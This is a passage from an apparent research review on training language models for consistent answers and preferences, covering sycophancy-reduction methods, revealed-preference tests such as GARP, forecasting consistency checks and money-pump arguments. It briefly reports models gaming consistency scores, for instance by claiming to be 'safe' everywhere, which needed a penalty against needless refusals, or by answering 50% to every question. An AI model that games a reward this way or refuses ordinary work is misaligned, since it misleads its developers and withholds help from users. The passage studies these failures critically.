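| Change | Usual objective, log p | Order score | Total |
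|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| Raise q to 0.8 | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Lower p to 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.32 | −1.93 |

The usual objective does not depend on q, so it does not reward the first change. The order score rewards both changes, including the one that makes the model consistently wrong. Together, the objective and the order score favour the change that keeps the labelled answer and extends it to the other order.

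Without the usual objective, a model can score well on consistency in useless ways. *Self-CTRL* reports that models often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. The training needed a separate reward against needless refusals, among other safeguards. Similarly, a model could score well on consistent preferences just by always choosing the longer text.

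These scores also penalise indifference. A model that picks A half the time in both orders is treating the orders identically, but its order score is −0.5 because two independent picks disagree half the time. A model scores 0 only if it always picks the same option in both orders. A developer who wants the model to keep giving similar probabilities to closely matched options could compare the probabilities instead, for example with −(p − q)².

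Writing φ may be difficult too, but Pres, Li and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing consistent answers, and for forced choices the check is trivial. They suggest using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning or as a filter that discards inconsistent answers when the model is in use. They also suggest that developers could sample a model's answers, select or construct a consistent set, and tune the model on that set in the ordinary way.

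### A neutral prompt as the target

Most of the experiments so far concern sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards the user's stated opinion. Pres, Li and colleagues treat this as a form of inconsistency, since a factual question should get the same answer whatever opinion the user states.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, use the model's own unbiased answer as the training target. The model first answers a neutral prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. The researchers then add a remark such as "I like answer A" and train the model to still give its original answer. Training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others.

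The loss here is the standard instruction-tuning loss, computed on one prompt and one target answer at a time. The relation between prompts affects training only through the choice of target answers. This qualifies the argument against per-example objectives, because they can teach consistency if someone builds the examples from related prompts.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. They first copied the activations from a neutral prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it read the version with the user's opinion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

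Activation consistency training aims to make this effect permanent. Its loss is the squared distance between two sets of activations, averaged over the model's layers and the matching positions in the text:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(neutral prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h₀ for those of the original model. Training on every position was unstable, so the researchers used only the text that both prompts share at the end.

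They trained five models on questions from three collections and tested them on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They also tried DPO, with the answer to the neutral prompt as the chosen reply and the answer to the opinionated prompt as the rejected one. These are the shares of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion:

| Model | Before | Bias-augmented | Activation | DPO |
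|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 13 percentage points in most cases. Gemini had less room to improve and gained little. DPO was the best method for the smallest Gemma model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. Random guessing among four options would avoid the suggested answer 75% of the time, so the smallest Gemma model still often followed users' suggestions after either kind of consistency training.

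The measure doesn't reflect consistency alone, because a model may choose the suggested answer by mistake even without the suggestion. Still, ordinary accuracy can't explain much of the change, because bias-augmented training moved accuracy on the unmodified questions by less than two points in every model.

It matters that the target comes from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

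The two forms of consistency training produced similar results but changed the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, bias-augmented training pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, while activation training barely raised the probability of the target answers. A model can therefore give consistent answers without processing the two prompts in the same way.

### Correcting the answers a model currently gives

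Bias-augmented training keeps the target answers fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) that this encourages models to memorise surface features of the examples. Their method has the model write a new answer at each step and corrects that answer token by token.

The procedure uses two copies of the same model. The student, which the researchers train, reads the prompt with the user's opinion and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, reads the neutral prompt and calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's answer:

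gap at a token = log p(token) for the student − log p(token) for the teacher

Suppose the user has suggested option C, and the student writes "C" with probability 0.6. The teacher, whose prompt omits the suggestion, gives "C" a probability of only 0.05. The student's log-probability minus the teacher's is log 12, or about 2.5, so training makes "C" less probable. If the student writes "D" with probability 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, so training makes "D" more probable. The average difference over the student's answers is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of measure that RLHF uses to limit drift. Here it pulls the model towards its own behaviour on the prompt without the suggestion.

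Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b on about 14,000 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 others. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after the supervised version and 8.1% after on-policy training. (The paper also gives a range of 6.7% to 8.6% for the three on-policy models, which can't average 8.1%, so at least one of these figures is slightly off.)

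They also report an "invariance rate", the chance that an answer to the neutral prompt matches an answer to the opinionated one. This equals one plus the average of φ, so it measures what Pres, Li and colleagues want to optimise. It exceeded 88% for all three models after on-policy training. Accuracy on the neutral questions hardly changed, which suggests that the models didn't become consistent by getting both versions wrong.

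On-policy training also did less damage to general ability. The supervised version lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about seven. On-policy training requires more computation, since the student has to write new answers throughout training and the teacher has to score them. Han and colleagues compared their method only with supervised consistency training, so it is unclear how it would fare against ordinary RLHF or DPO with suitable data.

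### A majority vote across wordings

All these methods need a prompt that the model already answers well. When a question merely has several equivalent wordings, none of them is neutral, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) takes a vote among the model's answers to the different wordings.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to seven wordings of a question and "no" to three. Flip-Flop Consistency takes "yes" as the label and trains the model to give it for all ten. A second part of the loss averages the model's probabilities on the majority wordings where it was most confident, and moves its probabilities on the other wordings towards that average. If no single answer accounts for more than half the responses, the method skips the question.

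The researchers measure agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings produce the same answer. In this example, it is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 53%. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with 11 datasets, each with between 4 and 15 wordings. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. They also tested the majority label without the second part of the loss, and an older method called swarm distillation, which pulls each wording's probabilities towards those of the others without a vote. These are averages over the datasets, with F1 as the measure of correct classification:

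| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority label only | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5% | 56.5 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the majority label. The more elaborate part of the method did not improve average agreement and raised F1 by 0.6 points.

The model also became more accurate without seeing any correct answers, because its majority answer was often right. Where the majority answer was wrong, agreement could rise without improving accuracy. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

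The improvement generally extended to wordings left out of training, and often to other datasets. Agreement rose in 64 of the 80 combinations of training and test dataset, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. This supports the idea that models can learn to be consistent in general, at least for rewordings. But all these results come from one small model and from questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

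### What would change for preference cycles

None of the experiments with these four methods counted preference cycles. *ConsistRM* (2026) is more relevant because it trains language models to judge other models' answers. It rewards consistent verdicts and critiques without using human labels, but a model can give the same verdicts every time and still have preferences that form a cycle.

Methods that rely on a neutral prompt are hard to apply to bias from the order of options because, as Chua and colleagues point out, nobody can write a prompt that lists two options in no order. Training on a different bias might still reduce order bias indirectly, since training on one bias reduced eight others.

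Activation training could even make preferences less consistent. If a prompt labels the options A and B, a consistent model has to change its letter when the options swap places. Matching the model's activations at the end of the two prompts would encourage it to give the same letter, and so to choose by position. Pres, Li and colleagues distinguish invariance, where the answer should stay the same, from equivariance, where it should change in a particular way. Swapping labelled options requires equivariance.

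Voting has a different problem when there is one wording and two orders, because this gives only two votes. If the model changes its choice when the order is swapped, the vote is tied and Flip-Flop Consistency skips the question, so it leaves out the pairs that need correcting. Adding more wordings would break some of these ties.

Even then, making a model's answers agree on each pair could make cycles more frequent. Suppose a model prefers A to B in seven out of ten wordings, B to C in seven out of ten, and C to A in seven out of ten. If its answers to the three questions are independent, they form a cycle 37% of the time. Flip-Flop Consistency would train the model towards the majority answer on each pair. If that succeeded completely, agreement across wordings would rise from 53% to 100%, and the rate of cycles would rise from 37% to 100%.

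Preventing this requires a signal that covers all three questions at once. A developer could sample the model's choices, find the ranking that reverses as few of them as possible, and tune the model on it, much as REPAIR does with annotators' labels. In this example, however, reversing any one of the three majorities would break the cycle, and the votes provide no basis for choosing which.

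## Penalties derived from the axioms of rational choice

Pres, Li and colleagues leave developers to decide which relations between answers to score. A developer who checks only swapped order and negation will miss preference cycles, and it is hard to know when a list of checks is complete. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes taking the checks from representation theorems, which are results in decision theory of this form:

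choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective explains them

The objective can be a utility function, a set of probabilities, or both. In the simplest case, a model picks a winner from every pair of items in a finite set. Some ranking explains those choices if and only if they contain no cycle. Checking for cycles is therefore a complete test of whether the choices follow a ranking, and it requires only the model's own answers, without annotators or correct answers.

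Andrews, an economist at MIT, applies this idea to betting, shopping and investing. In each case, a developer generates artificial problems, collects the model's answers and calculates a penalty for contradictions. The developer could report the penalty as a test result or add it to the training objective, as Pres, Li and colleagues suggest for consistency scores. This is only a proposal, and Andrews reports no experiment that trained a model on any of the penalties.

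### Betting against a model's probabilities

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If it bets according to these probabilities, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells it half of each ticket, for 60 cents in total. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays out 50 cents and keeps 10 cents whether or not it rains. Half a unit is staked on each event, so the model loses 0.1 per unit staked.

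The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can guarantee a profit in this way if and only if the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Andrews uses the best guaranteed profit as the penalty:

L = highest value, over all sets of stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the trader's profit in the worst case

trader's profit = Σ bᵢ × (outcomeᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. In the example both stakes are −0.5, so the profit is −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 whether or not it rains. L is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, both would have to move from 0.6 to 0.5, a change of 0.1.

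A complete check can find contradictions that simpler rules miss. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.5 to rain in New York, 0.3 to rain in both cities and 0.8 to rain in at least one. These probabilities are correctly ordered, since rain in both cities is less likely than rain in each city, and rain in at least one is more likely. But the probabilities for the two cities must add up to the same total as the probabilities for "both" and "at least one". The totals are 1.0 and 1.1, so a trader can make a guaranteed profit of 0.025 per unit staked.

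### Purchases that contradict each other

For preferences, Andrews has the model spend a budget at different prices. Suppose it has $10 each time. It buys five oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, but five apples when the prices are swapped.

On the first occasion, five apples would have cost only $5, so the model revealed a preference for the oranges by choosing them. On the second occasion, five oranges would have cost only $5, so it revealed the opposite preference by choosing the apples. It could have bought the same fruit for half the money by swapping the two purchases.

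Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases. Bundle X is directly revealed preferred to bundle Y if the model bought X when it could have afforded Y. If X is revealed preferred to Y and Y to Z, then X is indirectly revealed preferred to Z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids chains that contradict a later or earlier purchase:

if X is revealed preferred to Y, directly or through a chain, the model must not buy Y when X costs less than it spends on Y

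The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function in which more is better.

GARP only gives a yes or no, so Andrews measures the size of a violation with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. This index relaxes the test by counting a purchase as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a share e of the money spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains, and the penalty is one minus the index. These are three possible pairs of purchases, each with a $10 budget:

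| Bought when apples cost $1 and oranges $2 | Bought when apples cost $2 and oranges $1 | Cost of the other bundle, each time | Index | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 oranges | 5 apples | $5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 apples, 4 oranges | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 apples, 3 oranges | 3 apples, 4 oranges | $11 | 1 | 0 |

The index can equal 1 even when the model's choices violate GARP. Suppose the model buys ten apples when both fruits cost $1, and five oranges when oranges cost $2 and apples still cost $1. This violates GARP, because ten apples would have cost exactly the $10 it spent on the oranges. But any e below 1 removes that comparison, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the developer draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and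 budget.

The index also depends only on the most serious contradiction. A batch with one serious contradiction gets the same score as a batch with twenty equally serious ones, so a model in training would get no reward for correcting nineteen of them.

### Beliefs and preferences together

A model could have consistent probabilities and make consistent purchases but fail to combine the two. Andrews's third test therefore checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can together explain a model's investments.

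Suppose the model buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When it has $300 to spend and rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets $1, it buys 110 rain tickets and 80 dry ones. When it has $30 to spend and the prices are reversed, it buys 8 rain tickets and 11 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model could not come close to affording the first set of tickets on the second occasion.

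But no single belief about the weather explains both investments. The test assumes that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so a model that buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much must think that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Its second investment would require it to think that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

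The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the complete condition for such data in 2015. Andrews turns this condition into a penalty by counting a difference between two payoffs only if the larger payoff still exceeds the smaller one after being multiplied by e. In this example, the contradiction disappears when e falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, so the penalty is about 0.27. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have run this test on a language model's choices.

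### Near-perfect scores on easy tests

Language models have passed the purchase test since 2023. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had GPT-3.5 make 25 budget decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than the average for the 347 people who did the same tasks. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the tasks with newer models. On the risk task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B 0.980 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.953. In comparable experiments, people have averaged between 0.881 and 0.980.

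Such scores are hard to reconcile with the contradictions found elsewhere, such as GPT-4o's inconsistent valuations of watersheds, partly because the budget tasks are easy to pass. A model that split its $10 at random on both of the fruit-buying occasions would contradict itself only one time in nine. A test with 25 purchases is much harder to pass by luck, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that random choices scored significantly lower than all four models. But a model that follows the simple rule of spending half its money on each good will never violate GARP, however many purchases it makes.

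Andrews notes that the GPT-3.5 tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, every violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two purchases. Longer cycles in which no two purchases conflict require at least three goods, so the 2023 tasks could not reveal these cycles, which matter most for model preferences. Developers can easily give a model hundreds of budgets with many goods, which would be tedious for people.

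The format of the questions also affects scores. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues asked a model for the 25 decisions one at a time, with its earlier choices still in the conversation. Llama and Qwen scored lower when all 25 tasks were in one prompt, and also when they had to choose from a list of 21 allocations instead of writing their own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others. It recommends using these tests to diagnose a trained model, but warns that a good score is not evidence of a stable utility function.

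### Tuning on purchases that obey the axiom

Developers could also teach consistency through examples instead of a penalty. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, did this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, not a language model. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program draws a random way to spend the budget and keeps it only if it and the shopper's earlier purchases together satisfy GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every accepted history fits some utility function, so the researchers didn't have to choose one.

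They then tested the tuned model on 154 people from an earlier experiment, using each person's first 35 choices to predict later ones. Tuning reduced the average error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. Over the next ten choices, the tuned model predicted less accurately than the original for 33 people.

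The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from GARP. The artificial shoppers also spend their whole budget and buy less of a good when its price rises relative to their spending on it, and Chronos-2 could have improved by learning only these patterns. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't compare it with a version tuned on shoppers who keep to their budgets but violate GARP. They measured how well the model predicts people's choices, but not whether its predictions satisfy GARP.

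Using the same data to tune a language model's own preferences would be harder. Chronos-2 receives a shopper's history before each prediction, so it can infer that shopper's preferences. A language model usually answers each question in a new conversation. If its training examples came from thousands of shoppers with different tastes, it could learn to answer like a different shopper each time, and its choices could contradict one another even though every example was rational. Generating all the examples from one utility function would avoid this, but then the developer would have to choose the preferences.

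Aguiar and Kashaev prefer examples to Andrews's penalty because the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, developers have to decide how much weight to give it, and the efficiency index may be unreliable. They cite evidence that people's scores on the index are highly sensitive to how researchers design the test.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Forecasting provides the best evidence on training for consistency, because researchers can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) defines ten checks for groups of related questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 1, and an event should be at least as likely as anything that implies it.

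Like Andrews, they measure a violation by a trader's guaranteed profit, but their trader faces a market with logarithmic payoffs. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, this gives:

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 produce a violation of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 produce 0.057. Andrews's penalty is 0.05 in both cases, because each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to treat such cases alike. An error of a few percentage points matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

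A pair of forecasts for an event and its opposite counted as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which should add up to 1. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of such pairs. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested, but on simpler checks, such as whether a model gives Bitcoin a higher probability of passing $200,000 than $220,000. Those models probably also saw an event's possible outcomes together, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

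In Paleka and colleagues' tests, models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, partly because better models do better on both. The researchers then corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to remove the trader's profit. This reduced violations of the rule used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or other kinds of consistency.

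Training for accuracy alone has mixed effects on consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The average violation on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15%. Violations of the rule that two events can't be more likely together than either is alone fell by 75%, but violations of the rule that the probabilities of opposite events must add up to 1 rose by 46%.

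### A forecasting model trained with a penalty

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) added a consistency penalty to the training objective. For each forecasting question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related ones, such as its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered each question separately. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the root-mean-square difference between their total and 100% was about 22 percentage points.

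The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of questions and revise each forecast. The training loss has three parts with nearly equal weights:

loss = squared error against the outcome + violations of consistency + squared change from the original forecast

For opposite events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the violation is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The next table compares the full method with several alternatives, relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so a negative change is an improvement:

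| Method | Brier score | Violations, totals that should be 100% | Violations, narrower and broader events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
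| GPT-5.1 asked to remove all violations | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate. The model was slightly more accurate without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement in accuracy depended on reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues explain why with an election example. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. The reasoning behind the forecasts might show which one to change, even though the numbers alone don't.

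This is the closest existing test of Andrews's proposal for beliefs, but its loss also uses real outcomes, and it checks only three kinds of relation for violations. Another difference is that it trains a second model to reconcile forsecasts shown side by side, so GPT-5.1 itself remains as inconsistent as before when asked separate questions. A penalty on model preferences would have to work without such a second model if users are to get consistent answers in separate conversations.

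### Which axioms to impose

Every representation theorem comes with a standard of rationality, and some standards rule out reasonable behaviour. Andrews gives the example of ambiguity aversion, where someone prefers a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, whichever side of the unknown bet they can take. The joint test of beliefs and preferences would penalise this, although caution about unknown risks may be desirable in an AI system. It would also penalise a model for valuing money more in some situations than in others, as a person might if they became ill. Weaker axioms allow both behaviours, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests some of these axioms on people's investments.

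A developer faces a similar choice with a model that has several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, because its answers may violate GARP even though each ranking is consistent. The developer could accept this and require only that some mixture of rankings explain how often the model makes each choice. That standard is harder to check than GARP. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that checking it is NP-hard even when every question offers just two options, so no known method is fast for large numbers of options. The paper's algorithm still makes sizeable tests practical, cutting the time for one step with 35 options from 34 minutes to about 7 seconds.

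### Roles and rewording

Developers also have to decide which answers should agree. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a grocery shopper, and testing consistency only within the batch. Otherwise the penalty would apply when a model invests cautiously as a retired teacher and boldly as a young banker.

The evidence on roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues gave four models various ages, occupations and other personal characteristics. This didn't significantly change the models' efficiency scores, but it did change their choices in games about risk and sharing. Andrews cites a study by Wen, *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025), in which assigning roles such as economist or biotechnology expert made models violate GARP considerably more. A model that is consistent within each role can still have preferences that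 contradict each other across roles, and a penalty within batches can't detect this. Most users don't assign a role, so it is unclear which batch their questions would belong to.

Rewording is easier to deal with. Andrews suggests generating the formal problem first, describing it in several ways and putting the answers to all the descriptions in the same batch, so that any contradiction between them adds to the penalty. Otherwise, a habit of choosing by position can go unnoticed, as it can in tests of transitivity. If a model spends all its money on whichever fruit the prompt lists first, and apples always come first, it buys only apples and its index is 1. But if each fruit comes first when it costs $2, the model buys five oranges and then five apples, which are the contradictory purchases from the earlier example, with an index of 0.5.

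### Passing with trivial choices

Even when the order of the goods in the prompt varies, a model can get a penalty of zero by following a trivial rule that depends on the content, such as always buying only apples or always buying only oranges.

Probabilities have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question, and warn that a model trained on such checks might learn to exploit them. A complete test would catch this trick. If exactly one of three candidates must win, giving each of them 50% adds up to 150% and produces a penalty of 0.17. But giving each candidate a third would reduce the penalty to zero, even if one of them had already dropped out.

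*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compares a model's efficiency index on moral choices with the scores of 1,000 random sets of answers. The comparison can show that a high score is unlikely to come from guessing, but not that the model weighs the options sensibly. Andrews accepts that consistent beliefs and preferences can still be arbitrary or terrible, and therefore recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals.

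## Whether consistent preferences are better preferences

Removing a model's contradictions takes effort and computing time, but it makes the model's preferences easier to predict and the model harder to exploit. However, training that rewards consistent answers can also strengthen bad habits, and some answers that seem contradictory should differ.

### Predictability and trust

*Incoherent Values?* argues that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Suppose a model makes an acceptable choice in every situation its developers test. If those choices are unrelated, the developers can't use them to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Ajayi and colleagues therefore think coherence is probably necessary for any agent that has to act safely outside its training conditions.

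Predicting a model's choices takes far fewer queries if the model follows a strict ranking. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, but the model's choices on the 49 pairs of adjacent options in the ranking determine its choices on the other 1,176. If it judges every pair separately, the only way to learn a choice is to ask for it.

Still, a model can be predictable without being consistent, for example by always picking the first option listed. Knowing how a model ranks 50 options also does little to help people predict how it will rank a 51st. For that, they need to know which features of an option the model responds to, and whether it responds to them the same way in other cases. The argument from trust therefore supports stable standards that carry over to new cases, not just preferences without cycles.

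### Three trades and a loss

The classic argument against preference cycles is the money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic who is choosing between three contracts in 1955:

| Contract | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|
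| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic cares more about prestige when two salaries are close and more about money when they are far apart, and therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with contract A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange. The academic pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, after which the dean can repeat the cycle.

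The argument has five premises:

1. The academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. Each preference is strong enough to survive a small payment.
3. The academic accepts any trade for something preferable.
4. The preferences stay the same throughout.
5. It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, if you knew in advance which trades were coming.

The first four premises imply the loss, and the fifth is needed to conclude that the loss is a fault in the preferences. The condition about knowing the trades matters because a dealer with inside information can make money from perfectly rational people.

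When a language model makes the trades, its user usually bears the loss. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who let a model allocate their money also give authority to the model's preferences.

### Pumping a language model

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) applied the argument to language models in *Dutch books and money pumps*. According to Andrews, they showed that a trader could exploit models' intransitive preferences with money pumps and their inconsistent probabilities with bets guaranteed to win. They also proposed correcting a model's outputs afterwards, which would protect a user without changing the model.

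The wording of a prompt can make a model easier to exploit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns. Adding irrelevant details to the context could increase the inconsistency tenfold. A trader who controls the wording may therefore do much better than a standard consistency test suggests.

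A low rate of cycles offers little protection against exploitation. Fifty options contain 19,600 triples, so if 1% of them are cyclic, a trader who needs only one cycle has 196 to choose from.

Random errors can also let a trader repeatedly take money from a model with a consistent ranking. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C, ignores small payments, and goes against its ranking in 10% of answers. A trader who charges a small fee per swap can keep offering C in exchange for A until the model accepts by mistake, which takes ten offers on average. Trading it back up to B and then A takes about two more. The trader collects three payments in each round of roughly 12 offers.

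This works only if the model treats each offer as new. A simple program could block it by recording past trades and refusing to buy back anything the model had recently sold. For shopping or investing, this safeguard may be cheaper and more reliable than retraining the model.

### Seeing the trades coming

An agent that knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the standard pump. In a version where only the last trade costs money, the academic can reason backwards: "If I accept B, I will then pay to get A back. So the second trade gives me A minus a payment, and I prefer C to that." The academic accepts C, turns down B, and pays nothing.

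Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard version and changes the order of the offers. The academic still starts with A, but now the trading stops as soon as they accept an offer:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, minus a small payment | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, the academic would take C over A. Declining the second offer therefore leads to C, so the academic would accept B. Declining the first leads to B, and the academic prefers A minus a small payment to B. Looking ahead therefore makes the academic pay at the first offer, even though declining all three would have kept A for free.

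Someone could also refuse to pay. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* disputes the second premise, arguing that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. A trader could offer a tiny chance of having to pay $1, but would need some physical way to generate that probability. Gustafsson replies that anyone who truly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. In practice, a preference too weak to be worth a cent wouldn't cost a user much.

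### Gaps in preferences

A more serious objection concerns agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between a teaching job and a job in music. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra $500 for teaching would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a gap, and their preferences violate the completeness axiom.

A trader might try to exploit this gap. The person starts with the teaching job and the extra $500, and swaps it for the music job because they don't prefer either. They then swap the music job for the teaching job without the $500, which leaves them $500 worse off.

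In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a rule that avoids this problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested it, and Petersen (2023) formalized it. Under this rule, the agent never accepts an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The person who gave up the better-paid teaching job for the music job would therefore refuse to switch to the worse-paid teaching job.

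The same rule even protects the academic from the three offers in the table. By the third offer, they have already turned down B, which they prefer to C, so they refuse C and keep A. Knowing this, they can safely decline the earlier offers as well. But they have then chosen A over C, even though they prefer C to A when those are the only two options.

The disagreement is therefore about whether past offers may influence a choice. Gustafsson assumes that only outcomes still available should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, and conclude that rational agents need not behave as if they maximised expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley adds that exploitation does not appear in the theorems often cited to support expected utility, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Showing why an agent should satisfy the theorems' axioms requires a separate argument.

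These defences work only if the agent remembers earlier offers or can anticipate later ones. A chatbot that handles each offer in a new conversation can do neither, so the simple money pump applies better to it than to most people.

Gaps could also explain some of the dips in the ladder experiment from *Incoherent Values?*. If a model has a gap between a person's happiness and an alligator's life, making the person slightly happier need not give it a preference, so its forced answers may depend on incidental wording.

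### When consistency strengthens bad behaviour

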